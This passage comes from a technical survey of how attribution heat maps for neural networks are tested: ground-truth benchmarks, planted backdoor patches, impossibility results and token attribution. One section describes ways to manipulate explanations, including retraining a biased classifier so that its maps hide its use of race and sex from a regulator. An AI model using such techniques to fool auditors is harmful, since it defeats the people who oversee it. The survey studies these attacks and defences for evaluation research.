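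That experiment used ten single-number blocks and no noise, so an input might be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The sum of the first five features classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is always 1 for those five and 0 for the others. The gradient therefore shows which features could contain the signal, but not which one does in a given input. Gradient times input would pick out the second feature in this example because the others are zero. This doesn't work in BlockMNIST because the null block also has bright pixels.

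Adversarial training on this task allowed an attacker to shift every feature by up to 0.35, and the resulting networks highlighted only the feature that held the signal. The simple sum can't survive such an attack, because shifting five features by 0.35 changes it by 1.75, enough to reverse its sign. One function that does survive ignores small values:

f(x) = sum over the first five features of [ReLU(x_j − 0.35) − ReLU(−x_j − 0.35)]

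At the input above, its slope is 1 for the second feature and 0 for all the others. An attacker can reduce the output from 0.65 to 0.30 but can't change its sign.

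## Tests with a known correct answer

In deletion and retraining tests, researchers evaluate a map by how a network responds to damaged images, without a correct map for comparison. They have also built artificial cases in which they know at least part of the correct answer. Each method of building these cases relies on a different assumption.

| What researchers build | What they know | What they assume |
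|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with planned features | Which features determine the label | The trained network uses all of those features |
| A planted backdoor | Which patch triggers a prediction | A method that finds the patch also finds less obvious evidence |
| A network with weights set by hand | Exactly which pixels affect the output | Methods behave similarly on trained networks |
| A network with some connections cut | Which pixels can't affect an output | A method that marks the right region marks the right pixels in it |
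| Objects with removable parts | How far the output falls without each part | The parts act separately |

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows why planning the data isn't enough to establish the correct answer. The paper describes a network trained on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The plan was for both shapes to matter. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the shapes near the edge, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. A map that ignored the centre would therefore have been wrong according to the plan, even though it correctly described the network. Two training images are an extreme case, but larger datasets can also offer a network more than one way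 to get the right answer.

A backdoor gives firmer knowledge of what caused a prediction. To create one, researchers add a small patch to training images of many kinds and give them all the same label. If adding the patch to a new picture of a dog then changes the prediction to that label, the patch must have caused the change, and a good map of contributions should mark it. The white circle that Schinagl and colleagues added to photographs of sunglasses is a weaker case, because the network could have recognised the visible sunglasses without the circle. But even a real backdoor tests only whether a method can find one small and unusually powerful cue.

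### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty about training by choosing every weight themselves. Their main network names the most common colour among four coloured patches on a dark background. It begins with groups of ReLUs that each recognise one whole number N:

I_>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_>N−1(x) − I_>N(x))

For whole numbers, I_>i is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so I_N is 1 only when x equals N. Three of these make a detector for a colour, such as the orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0:

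C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_255(r) + I_127(g) + I_0(b) − 2)

An exact match gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If the green value is 128 instead, the result is 0. Later layers count the detections, so each logit is the number of pixels of one colour. After the softmax, pixels of the winning colour raise its probability and pixels of the other three patch colours lower it. The correct map is therefore 1 at pixels of the winning colour, −1 at pixels of the other three patch colours and 0 in the background.

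Zhang and colleagues give each map an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the attribution covers those pixels). A method fails if it scores below 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and occlusion, black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion, background colour as baseline | Pass |
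| DeepSHAP, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network | Passes if signs are ignored, but often confuses evidence for and against |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how it divides the picture into segments |
| Grad-CAM, and two methods that search for a mask on the input or an inner layer | Pass for the winning colour, but can't show evidence against it |

The background had a value of 20 in each colour channel, which a person can barely tell from black. But black is an unknown colour for this network, and using it as the baseline was enough to make integrated gradients fail. For a second network, which counts white pixels on a truly black background, integrated gradients with a black baseline was almost perfect.

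A method that fails these tests can't be relied on for every network, but passing them proves little about how it performs on trained networks. The hand-built detectors' outputs also change unusually abruptly. Along the straight path from the background colour to orange, the detector's output stays at 0 until the last 1/362 of the way, then rises to 1, so measuring this rise with integrated gradients requires very closely spaced points.

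The same network provides a direct check on deletion tests. Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour the network wasn't built for and feed into the counting layers through random connections. This imitates the unpredictable behaviour of a trained network on unfamiliar images. They then ranked eight attribution methods with three common tests, which replaced pixels with black, and compared each ranking with the one based on the correct maps:

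| Test | Rank correlation, with random response to unknown colours | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the random response, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. This confirms that unfamiliar inputs alone can invalidate the test, as Picard and colleagues suspected. It doesn't show how inaccurately insertion ranks methods on real networks, because Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of the response.

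### Cutting the connections

In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, took a middle course. They kept trained networks but controlled which parts of the input could reach which output. They combined four photographs into a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell in the right cell:

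L = positive attribution in the class's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and an even spread scores 0.25. They used three settings:

- In GridPG, the network processes the whole grid at once, and any cell can affect any class. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the second dog may really raise the score of the first one's breed, so a map that marks both may be correct.
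- In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end. No cell can affect another cell's score, so any attribution outside the right cell is certainly wrong.
- In DiPart, the layers process the whole grid but each cell has its own classifier, so only neighbouring pixels near the border can leak in.

For DiFull and DiPart, two opposite corners show the same class. A method that marks typical features of the class, whether or not they affected the output, will mark both corners.

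Rao and colleagues ran the tests on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, and attributed the output to the input pixels, a middle layer or the last convolutional layer. In GridPG, gradient methods did poorly at the input, where positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Grad-CAM also did badly there. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes largely from explaining only the end of the network, which is an easier task.

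In DiFull, the gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer, which is expected because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM, however, marked both copies of the repeated class because it averages gradients over the whole grid before weighting the activation maps. RISE also failed on many grids because its random masks cover pixels from several cells at once, so those pixels share credit.

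### Smoothing the finished map

Rao and colleagues blurred the finished maps with a Gaussian filter, which greatly improved the poor GridPG scores at the input for both integrated gradients and gradient times input on VGG11. With the widest filter, integrated gradients at the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same images more often, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80.

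A small example shows how blurring can help without any new information. Suppose the right cell has four pixels and the wrong cell has four:

| | Right cell | Wrong cell | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, −2, 3, −2 | 2, −3, 2, −3 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Averaged within each cell | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 2/2 = 1 |

The original map already showed that the correct cell helped and the wrong cell hurt, since their attributions total 2 and −2. The score counts only positive attributions, so it did not reflect this until averaging cancelled positive pixels against negative ones. Averaging preserves the totals, and therefore completeness, but it lowers the resolution, so the map no longer supports claims about individual pixels. The widest filter had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels in cells 224 pixels wide, so its map shows little more than which cell mattered.

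On ResNet18, however, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which centres each layer's inputs around zero and so makes the signs of individual contributions almost arbitrary, while the constants carry the information about direction. If the signs are arbitrary, averaging the contributions can't recover their total. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalization, gradient times input no longer benefited from blurring there either.

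### Removing parts and patches

Grids show which cell should receive the attribution, but not how to divide it within the cell. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with computer-drawn birds that have five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of parts. Half of the 50,000 training images have random parts missing, so a bird without a beak is a familiar input. The researchers remove each part in turn, record the drop in the logit, and compare the drops with the attribution that falls on each part.

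They call these drops an estimate of the ground truth and say that it assumes a simplified model that treats each part separately. The running example at (2, 1, 0) violates this assumption, and its estimated importances would all be zero. Real classifiers of these birds could behave similarly, since a few of the five parts are often enough to identify the species.

The table shows the average rank correlation between attributions and drops, converted from the published scores, which run from 0 to 1:

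| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the network, and none scores close to 1. Hesse and colleagues also tested whether maps include the parts a prediction needs and whether they change with the class. Integrated gradients had the best average across all these tests among methods that work on any network. BagNet, a classifier designed to be explainable, had the highest score overall, 0.90 out of 1. It scores small patches of the picture separately and combines the results, so its maps follow directly from how it computes the output.

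The same group extended the idea to photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024). They divide each ImageNet picture into 16 patches, delete one at a time, and compute the rank correlation between the drop in the logit and the sum of the attributions in the deleted patch. The average over all pictures is the in-domain single-deletion score. They first fine-tune the network on a set of pictures, half of which have one patch missing, so that the test pictures resemble its training data. The missing patch is chosen at random, so its position can't reveal the class the way the masks in retraining tests can.

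Fine-tuning could change what the network relies on, but ResNet50's accuracy rose only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its confidence in the correct class changed by just 0.05 on average. The rankings were also similar whether networks were fine-tuned and tested with a constant colour, random noise or a blur as the replacement. All correlated at 0.96 or more with the constant-colour ranking, whereas Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings were unstable.

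On ResNet50, integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline did best, at 0.255, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236. SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method that the researchers combined it with. Under ordinary incremental deletion, it usually had the opposite effect:

| Method | Single deletion | With SmoothGrad | Incremental deletion | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | −0.005 | 0.124 | 0.188 |
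| Integrated gradients | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.162 | 0.224 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.528 | 0.510 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad makes maps less correct. This may be partly because their test sums thousands of pixel scores in each patch, which already cancels much of the speckle. SmoothGrad then has little left to remove, but it still gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model. But SmoothGrad came first on two of three bird classifiers in the comparison by Myana and colleagues.

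Ignoring signs also hurt the better methods, although squaring the scores had helped in ROAR. The number of deletions may explain the difference. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every step of incremental deletion, signed scores did better in that test too. Signs thus seem to be useful for describing small changes to a picture, and magnitudes seem more useful once most of it has been deleted.

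Architecture had a large effect on scores. They were higher for VGG16 than for ResNet50 and lowest for a vision transformer, and they fell as networks became deeper or wider. Removing batch normalization and other added constants raised scores, as did explaining the logit instead of the probability. BagNet reached a score of 0.797, but its accuracy was 68.4%, more than 8 points below ResNet50's.

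### Where the object is and what the model used

Many papers skip such constructions and measure how well a map overlaps an outline of the object. An outline, like the box around the butterfly, can't show what the model used. Gains in overlap, including those of Entropy-Regularized IG, so don't necessarily mean greater faithfulness. In *Playing the Network Backward*, overlap improved while the pixel-flipping result got worse.

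Overlap is better evidence when someone has checked that the model ignores the rest of the picture. FunnyBirds tests this by removing one background object at a time. For most of its networks, a removal almost never lowered the logit by 5% or more, so attribution on those objects is probably wrong. Few photograph datasets allow this test.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026), Cedro and Chlebus used overlap to test whether larger models have better explanations. They compared 11 networks with 7 to 303 million parameters on two sets of chest X-rays and one set of cat and dog images, using five attribution methods and two measures of overlap. The largest model was clearly better in 11 of 90 statistical comparisons of model size. Smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most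 of the differences were small.

One of their measures takes as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and computes the share that falls inside it. A random ranking would on average score the outline's share of the picture, which gives a useful comparison:

| Dataset | Outline's share of the picture | Plain gradient, range over models | Integrated gradients, range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
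| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 25–30% | 20–24% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 32–37% | 33–36% |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 1.4% | 1.4–3.3% | 1.8–3.2% |

The maps were only slightly better than random rankings, so the study mostly compares weak maps with each other. The larger networks also had little or no advantage in accuracy on these tasks. The results therefore give no reason to expect better explanations from a larger model, but they can't rule out an improvement on tasks where larger models predict more accurately.

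The X-rays of collapsed lungs also show the limits of overlap scores. Most networks separated healthy from affected patients fairly well, with an AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) of up to 0.87, yet their maps barely overlapped the area doctors had marked. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside that area. The maps may also be wrong, or the marked areas may be too small for this measure. An overlap score can't distinguish these explanations, but covering the marked area and observing how the prediction changes would help.

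### How far the rankings agree

Since each test measures something slightly different, Hesse and colleagues recommend using several, as the software toolkit Quantus does. They scored 19 attribution methods on ResNet50 in four ways. Their single-deletion ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from the same test without fine-tuning. Calculated from the published scores, its correlation was about 0.67 with the ranking from removing bird parts and about 0.37 with the ranking from incremental deletion, which used the same kind of photographs as single deletion. Tests that remove one thing at a time therefore agree fairly well with each other, even on very different pictures, but much less with a test that removes things cumulatively. Integrated gradients with a constant baseline ranked first of the 19 on the birds, fifth on single deletion, and second to last on incremental deletion.

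## Manipulation, misleading gradients and impossibility results

The tests described so far use pictures and networks that nobody has tampered with, but someone who wants to mislead the reader of a heat map can change either one. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that changes too small to see can drastically alter a picture's gradient-based maps without changing the prediction. Nielsen and colleagues therefore want a map to change very little when a small alteration leaves the decision intact, and to change clearly when an attack alters the decision.

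### Changing the picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and produced maps of their own choosing. In one example, a picture keeps its class but its map spells out a sentence announcing the manipulation. To find an altered picture x̃ whose map h(x̃) resembles a target map t, they minimise

‖h(x̃) − t‖² + γ·‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖²

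The first term makes the map more like the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. The search depends on how the gradient changes with the input, but the gradient is constant within each linear region of a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore searched on a copy of the network with smoothed ReLUs and tested the results on the original.

They attacked six attribution methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, on an ImageNet classifier, using 100 pictures for each method. The manipulated maps closely resembled the target maps, which came from unrelated photographs. The predicted class stayed the same for every picture, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

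The running example can be manipulated by hand at (0.3, 0.2, 0), where the model isn't saturated:

| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, 5) |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.00628) | 0.5 | (1, 1, −5) |
| (0.29, 0.2, 0.00314) | 0.5 | (1, 1, 0) |

An attacker can reverse the score of x3 or hide x3 altogether, although all three gradients are exact.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the weakness by curvature. The inputs that share an output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient swings round while the output stays constant, the surface must bend sharply. In the running example it is corrugated, like a tin roof. For a network with smoothed ReLUs, they prove that

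‖n(x) − n(x̃)‖ ≤ β·C·d(x, x̃)

Here n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, C depends on the weights, and d is the distance along the surface, which can be much greater than the straight-line distance between two pictures. As before, β sets how sharply the smoothed ReLUs bend, so a smaller β gives a tighter bound.

This suggests a defence in which the original network makes the prediction and a copy with β of about 1 supplies the map. Dombrowski and colleagues used it to recover the original maps from manipulated pictures for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 passes instead of one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but that map is much harder to change.

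Softening creates an explanation gap, which can be large, because the map now describes the softened copy rather than the original network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) softened the ReLUs of a trained ResNet50. Its maps became almost impossible to manipulate, but its accuracy on the ten classes of Imagenette fell to 10%, the same as guessing, so those maps are little help in explaining a network that can classify.

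### Training a flatter network

Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to reduce the curvature during training by using a high learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is just below the level at which training breaks down, the weights can't settle where the loss curves sharply, because the next step would overshoot, so they end up in a flatter region, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. The loss is also flatter with respect to the input, because the first layer uses only products of weights and features, so any small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in the weights.

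They prove that a higher learning rate lowers the expected curvature with respect to the input, under assumptions that they call idealized. Training must be close to convergence, the loss must be smooth, and a signal-to-noise ratio inside the network must not fall as the learning rate rises. ReLU networks don't strictly meet the smoothness condition because of their kinks. The table shows results for ResNet50 on Imagenette:

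| Training | Accuracy | Change in map under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Explicit penalty on the gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| ReLUs softened after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The last column shows how far an attacker can turn the map's direction, on a scale from 0 to 2. A value of 0.61 means an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. The explicit penalty worked as well as the high learning rate but made training about four times slower.

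The ordinary network was also less accurate, so its learning rate may have been too low for the task, and part of the improvement may come from better training in general. The gains didn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. A high learning rate concentrated attention on fewer places, which made those maps easier to manipulate. Like adversarial training, training with a high learning rate also produces a different network.

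### Retraining a network to show a chosen map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex. Instead of removing the bias, the developer retrains the classifier to hide it from a regulator who inspects attributions. The training objective adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

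classification loss + λ · (average squared difference between the map and a chosen map)

They tried this on three ImageNet classifiers, with a chosen map that highlights only the frame of the picture. Grad-CAM's maps moved to the frame for 82 to 97% of 10,000 new images, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. In another version, they tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. With LRP, the swap worked about 95% of the time on VGG19 and never on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests, so passing them doesn't protect a method from this kind of manipulation.

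To check whether the retrained networks had begun to use other pixels, Heo and colleagues deleted pixels from pictures shown to a retrained DenseNet121. Deleting them in the order ranked by the original network's maps lowered the class score as much as it had in the original network, while following the new maps' order lowered it less than deleting pixels at random. So the retrained network still relied on much the same pixels as before, and its new maps were wrong.

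A deletion test would therefore have caught this developer. A more careful developer could also train the network to pass that test, just as researchers have altered a text model's responses to masked text to raise its faithfulness scores. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate than the plain gradient: producing a convincing false map lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose class is among the network's first five guesses, by about 10 percentage points. This is an advantage of averaging even where it doesn't make an unmanipulated network's map more accurate.

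*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why such retraining can succeed. A function defined on the thin surface where real data lie can be extended to the rest of the input space in many ways, so its slopes perpendicular to the surface can take any value. For example, suppose that in a lender's records a postcode variable p always equals a protected attribute s. For any applicant, the models f = s and f = p then give the same output, but their gradients with respect to (s, p) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gradients are correct, but a regulator would be wrong to conclude from the second that the model treats the two groups alike, because the gradient also depends on the model's outputs for applicants who don't exist.

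### Adding the same function to every logit

The first section gave two reasons to explain a logit instead of a probability. However, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that logit gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. Adding any differentiable function g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient, but the probabilities stay the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

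A classifier has two classes, cat with logit 2·x1 and dog with logit x1. The probability of cat is 1/(1 + exp(−x1)), which is 0.731 at the input (1, 1).

| Added to both logits | Logits at (1, 1) | P(cat) | Gradient of cat logit | Gradient of cat logit minus dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 1 | 0.731 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 100·x2 | 102, 101 | 0.731 | (2, 100) | (1, 0) |
| −2·x1 | 0, −1 | 0.731 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

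The three classifiers make the same predictions on every input, yet the map for "cat" can highlight x1, highlight the irrelevant x2 or be blank. Integrated gradients of the cat logit change in the same way. The training loss is also identical for all three, so it can't be used to choose between them. The last column avoids this problem by using the difference between two logits, which g doesn't affect. Unlike a probability, this difference doesn't level off near 1. However, the user has to choose a class to compare against, such as "dog" when explaining a "cat" prediction.

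Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients, which could look like anything, usually resemble the object because a logit also acts as an estimate of how common an image is within its class. Up to a constant, exp(S_c), where S_c is the logit for class c, can be read as the joint probability of the image and the class. On this reading, the gradient points towards more typical images of the class. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by training a network to match its implicit estimate to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and did better on tests of explanations, while a worse match had the opposite effect. The better match also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

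A clear gradient map may therefore show what cats look like rather than what the network uses to tell cats from dogs. Deletion tests that track the logit can't detect the difference, because they also measure how typical the altered image is. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking the probability or accuracy instead. They prove only that g could be large, not how much of an ordinary network's map comes from it.

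### What complete and linear attributions can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can work out from an attribution how the model behaves near an input. For example, would raising an applicant's credit score raise or lower the output? Their theorem has three premises:

1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify.
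2. The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
3. The model could be any member of a rich class, which can combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size form such a class.

The user sees the feature's attribution and answers "rises" or "falls" by any rule at all. Let p be the chance of a correct answer for the rising model on which the rule does worst, and q the same for falling models. The theorem states that

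p + q ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has p = q = 1/2, and someone who always answers "rises" has p = 1 and q = 0. In both cases p + q = 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means. The theorem limits what a user can guarantee for every model in the class, but it doesn't establish how often users will be wrong about the models they work with.

Three functions of a single feature show why the result holds. At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, completeness alone requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

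| Function | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 |
| max(x, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 |

The first two have the same attribution but move in opposite directions. The first and third are identical near the input but have different attributions because they differ near the baseline. By linearity, the same construction works for one term of a sum in a model with more features.

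These attributions are all correct as contributions, but problems arise when people use them to answer questions about sensitivity. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took SHAP-style scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

The plain gradient gives the right answer in all three rows, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove a proposition that supports it for sufficiently small changes. As stated, the proposition fixes one size of change for a whole class of models, and this claim is too strong for a rich class. The functions 0 and 100·(x − 1)² both have slope 0 at x = 1, but their values soon differ as x moves away from 1. How small a change must be depends on the model, as with the ripple in x3.

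To see whether the problem arises in trained networks, they used ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tried to predict the effect from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels, so the image result needn't apply to larger regions.

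A user with a precise question can often answer it by querying the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so eleven random trials have a 91% chance of revealing a change. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features may act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000.

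*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with a proof checked in the language Lean. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning it orders every pair. For example, training may produce one model that relies mainly on the first of two nearly identical features and another that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must therefore differ between the two models. Noise reduction can't remove this instability, because the models themselves differ.

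### A feature that helps without being related to the answer

Even a linear model with perfectly clean gradients can mislead. Imagine one microphone that records a signal z plus background hum η, and a second that records only the hum:

x1 = z + η, x2 = η

The task is to recover z. The model f = x1 − x2 does so exactly, with a gradient of (1, −1). But x2 is statistically unrelated to z, so nobody could predict z from it alone. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

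Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) propose in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They prove that in a slightly more general version of this example, the gradient, pixel flipping and a test that shuffles a feature's values all give the suppressor some importance. An alternative called the pattern, which is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, gives it none. In the microphone example, this covariance is the variance of z for x1 and zero for x2.

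The model does depend on x2. If z is 1 and the hum is 0.5, setting x2 to zero changes the output from 1 to 1.5. A score of zero for x2 would be unfaithful in the sense used so far, since it would predict no change. The mistake is to read the score as a fact about the world, for example that the hum carries information about the signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the target, and notes that people often assume attributions reveal the second.

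*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may give weight to a protected attribute just to remove its influence from other features. If a test score rises with age for reasons unrelated to ability, a model of ability may subtract the effect of age. An auditor who sees a large score for age could correctly conclude that the model depends on age, but would be wrong to infer that it treats age as a sign of ability. It would be equally wrong to advise changing a suppressor, since turning off the hum doesn't change what the speaker said.

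### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Developers often hope that heat maps will reveal a shortcut they don't know about, like the watermark in the first section. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a network "spurious" if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and "normal" if no signal switched more than 10%.

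They compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table shows the results for the tag on the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged images: map against the tag alone (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged images: map against the tag alone (low is good) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
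| Spurious against normal network, untagged images (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag almost as strongly when the network doesn't use it as when it does, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. SmoothGrad barely differs from the plain gradient in any row. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, where a heat map could at best show that the background matters, not that the blur is the reason.

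The last row represents a developer who has no tagged images to look at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem, which is plausible, since a map of contributions can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. A gradient map might still mark the place where the tag usually appears, because of feature leakage. The numbers are harder to interpret, because values below 0.4 mean that the two networks' maps differ considerably, but two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and normal networks and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all, but a developer with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

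Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew in advance about possible spurious signals. TCAV, one of the methods they used, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies. The table gives median ratings:

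| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made participants somewhat more doubtful of the spurious network, but not enough to reject it, even after a warning. Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it.

Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to use attributions to confirm a specific suspicion, by examining images that contain the suspected signal and computing attributions for the class it might favour. Developers can also test the suspicion without an attribution map, by adding the signal, such as a tag, to ordinary images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers used this test to determine which of their networks relied on spurious signals.

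## Attribution to words and tokens in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the tokens that follow. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't change by a small amount, so it has no slope of its own. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training, and backpropagation computes a slope for each of those numbers. The user then has to combine these slopes into one score for the token.

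### From embeddings to words

One way is to add up gradient times input over all of these numbers. If a token's embedding is (2, −1) and the slopes are (1, 3), the score is 2·1 + (−1)·3 = −1, so the token lowers the output by roughly 1 compared with an embedding of zeros. Another way is to take the length of the gradient, here √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2, which measures sensitivity and has no sign. For words of several tokens, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, add up the token scores. With integrated gradients, the word scores are still complete, because grouping the scores doesn't change their total.

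Path and smoothing methods also compute gradients at points between or around real inputs. A half-dimmed photograph is still recognisable, but a point halfway between two token embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any token. The model wasn't trained on such points, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles words.

Deleting a word can do more than remove information from a sentence. Removing "not" from "the film was not good" reverses its meaning, and removing "film" makes it ungrammatical. Deletion also moves every later word up one position. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the other tokens in their original positions and stops the model from attending to the missing token, but acknowledges that this may still produce unfamiliar inputs.

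A language model's output is also a sequence, but an attribution explains a single number. When the next word has several tokens, Proietti and colleagues predict each token given the correct earlier ones, average the model's loss over the word, and compute attributions for that average. Because the average is a loss, a word with a positive score made the prediction worse.

### What attention and normalization do to gradients

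Most language models are transformers, which combine tokens by attention. For each token, the model computes a query, and for every token it can attend to, a key and a value. The match between query and key gives a logit, a softmax turns the logits into weights A_i that add up to one, and the output is a weighted average of the values V_i:

O = A_1·V_1 + ... + A_n·V_n

A token can affect an attention head's output through its value vector or by changing the attention weights. Because the softmax saturates, the slope of a weight A with respect to its own logit, A·(1 − A), falls from 0.25 at A = 0.5 to about 0.01 at A = 0.99. Gradient-based attributions therefore give a token that receives nearly all the attention almost no credit for its effect on the weights.

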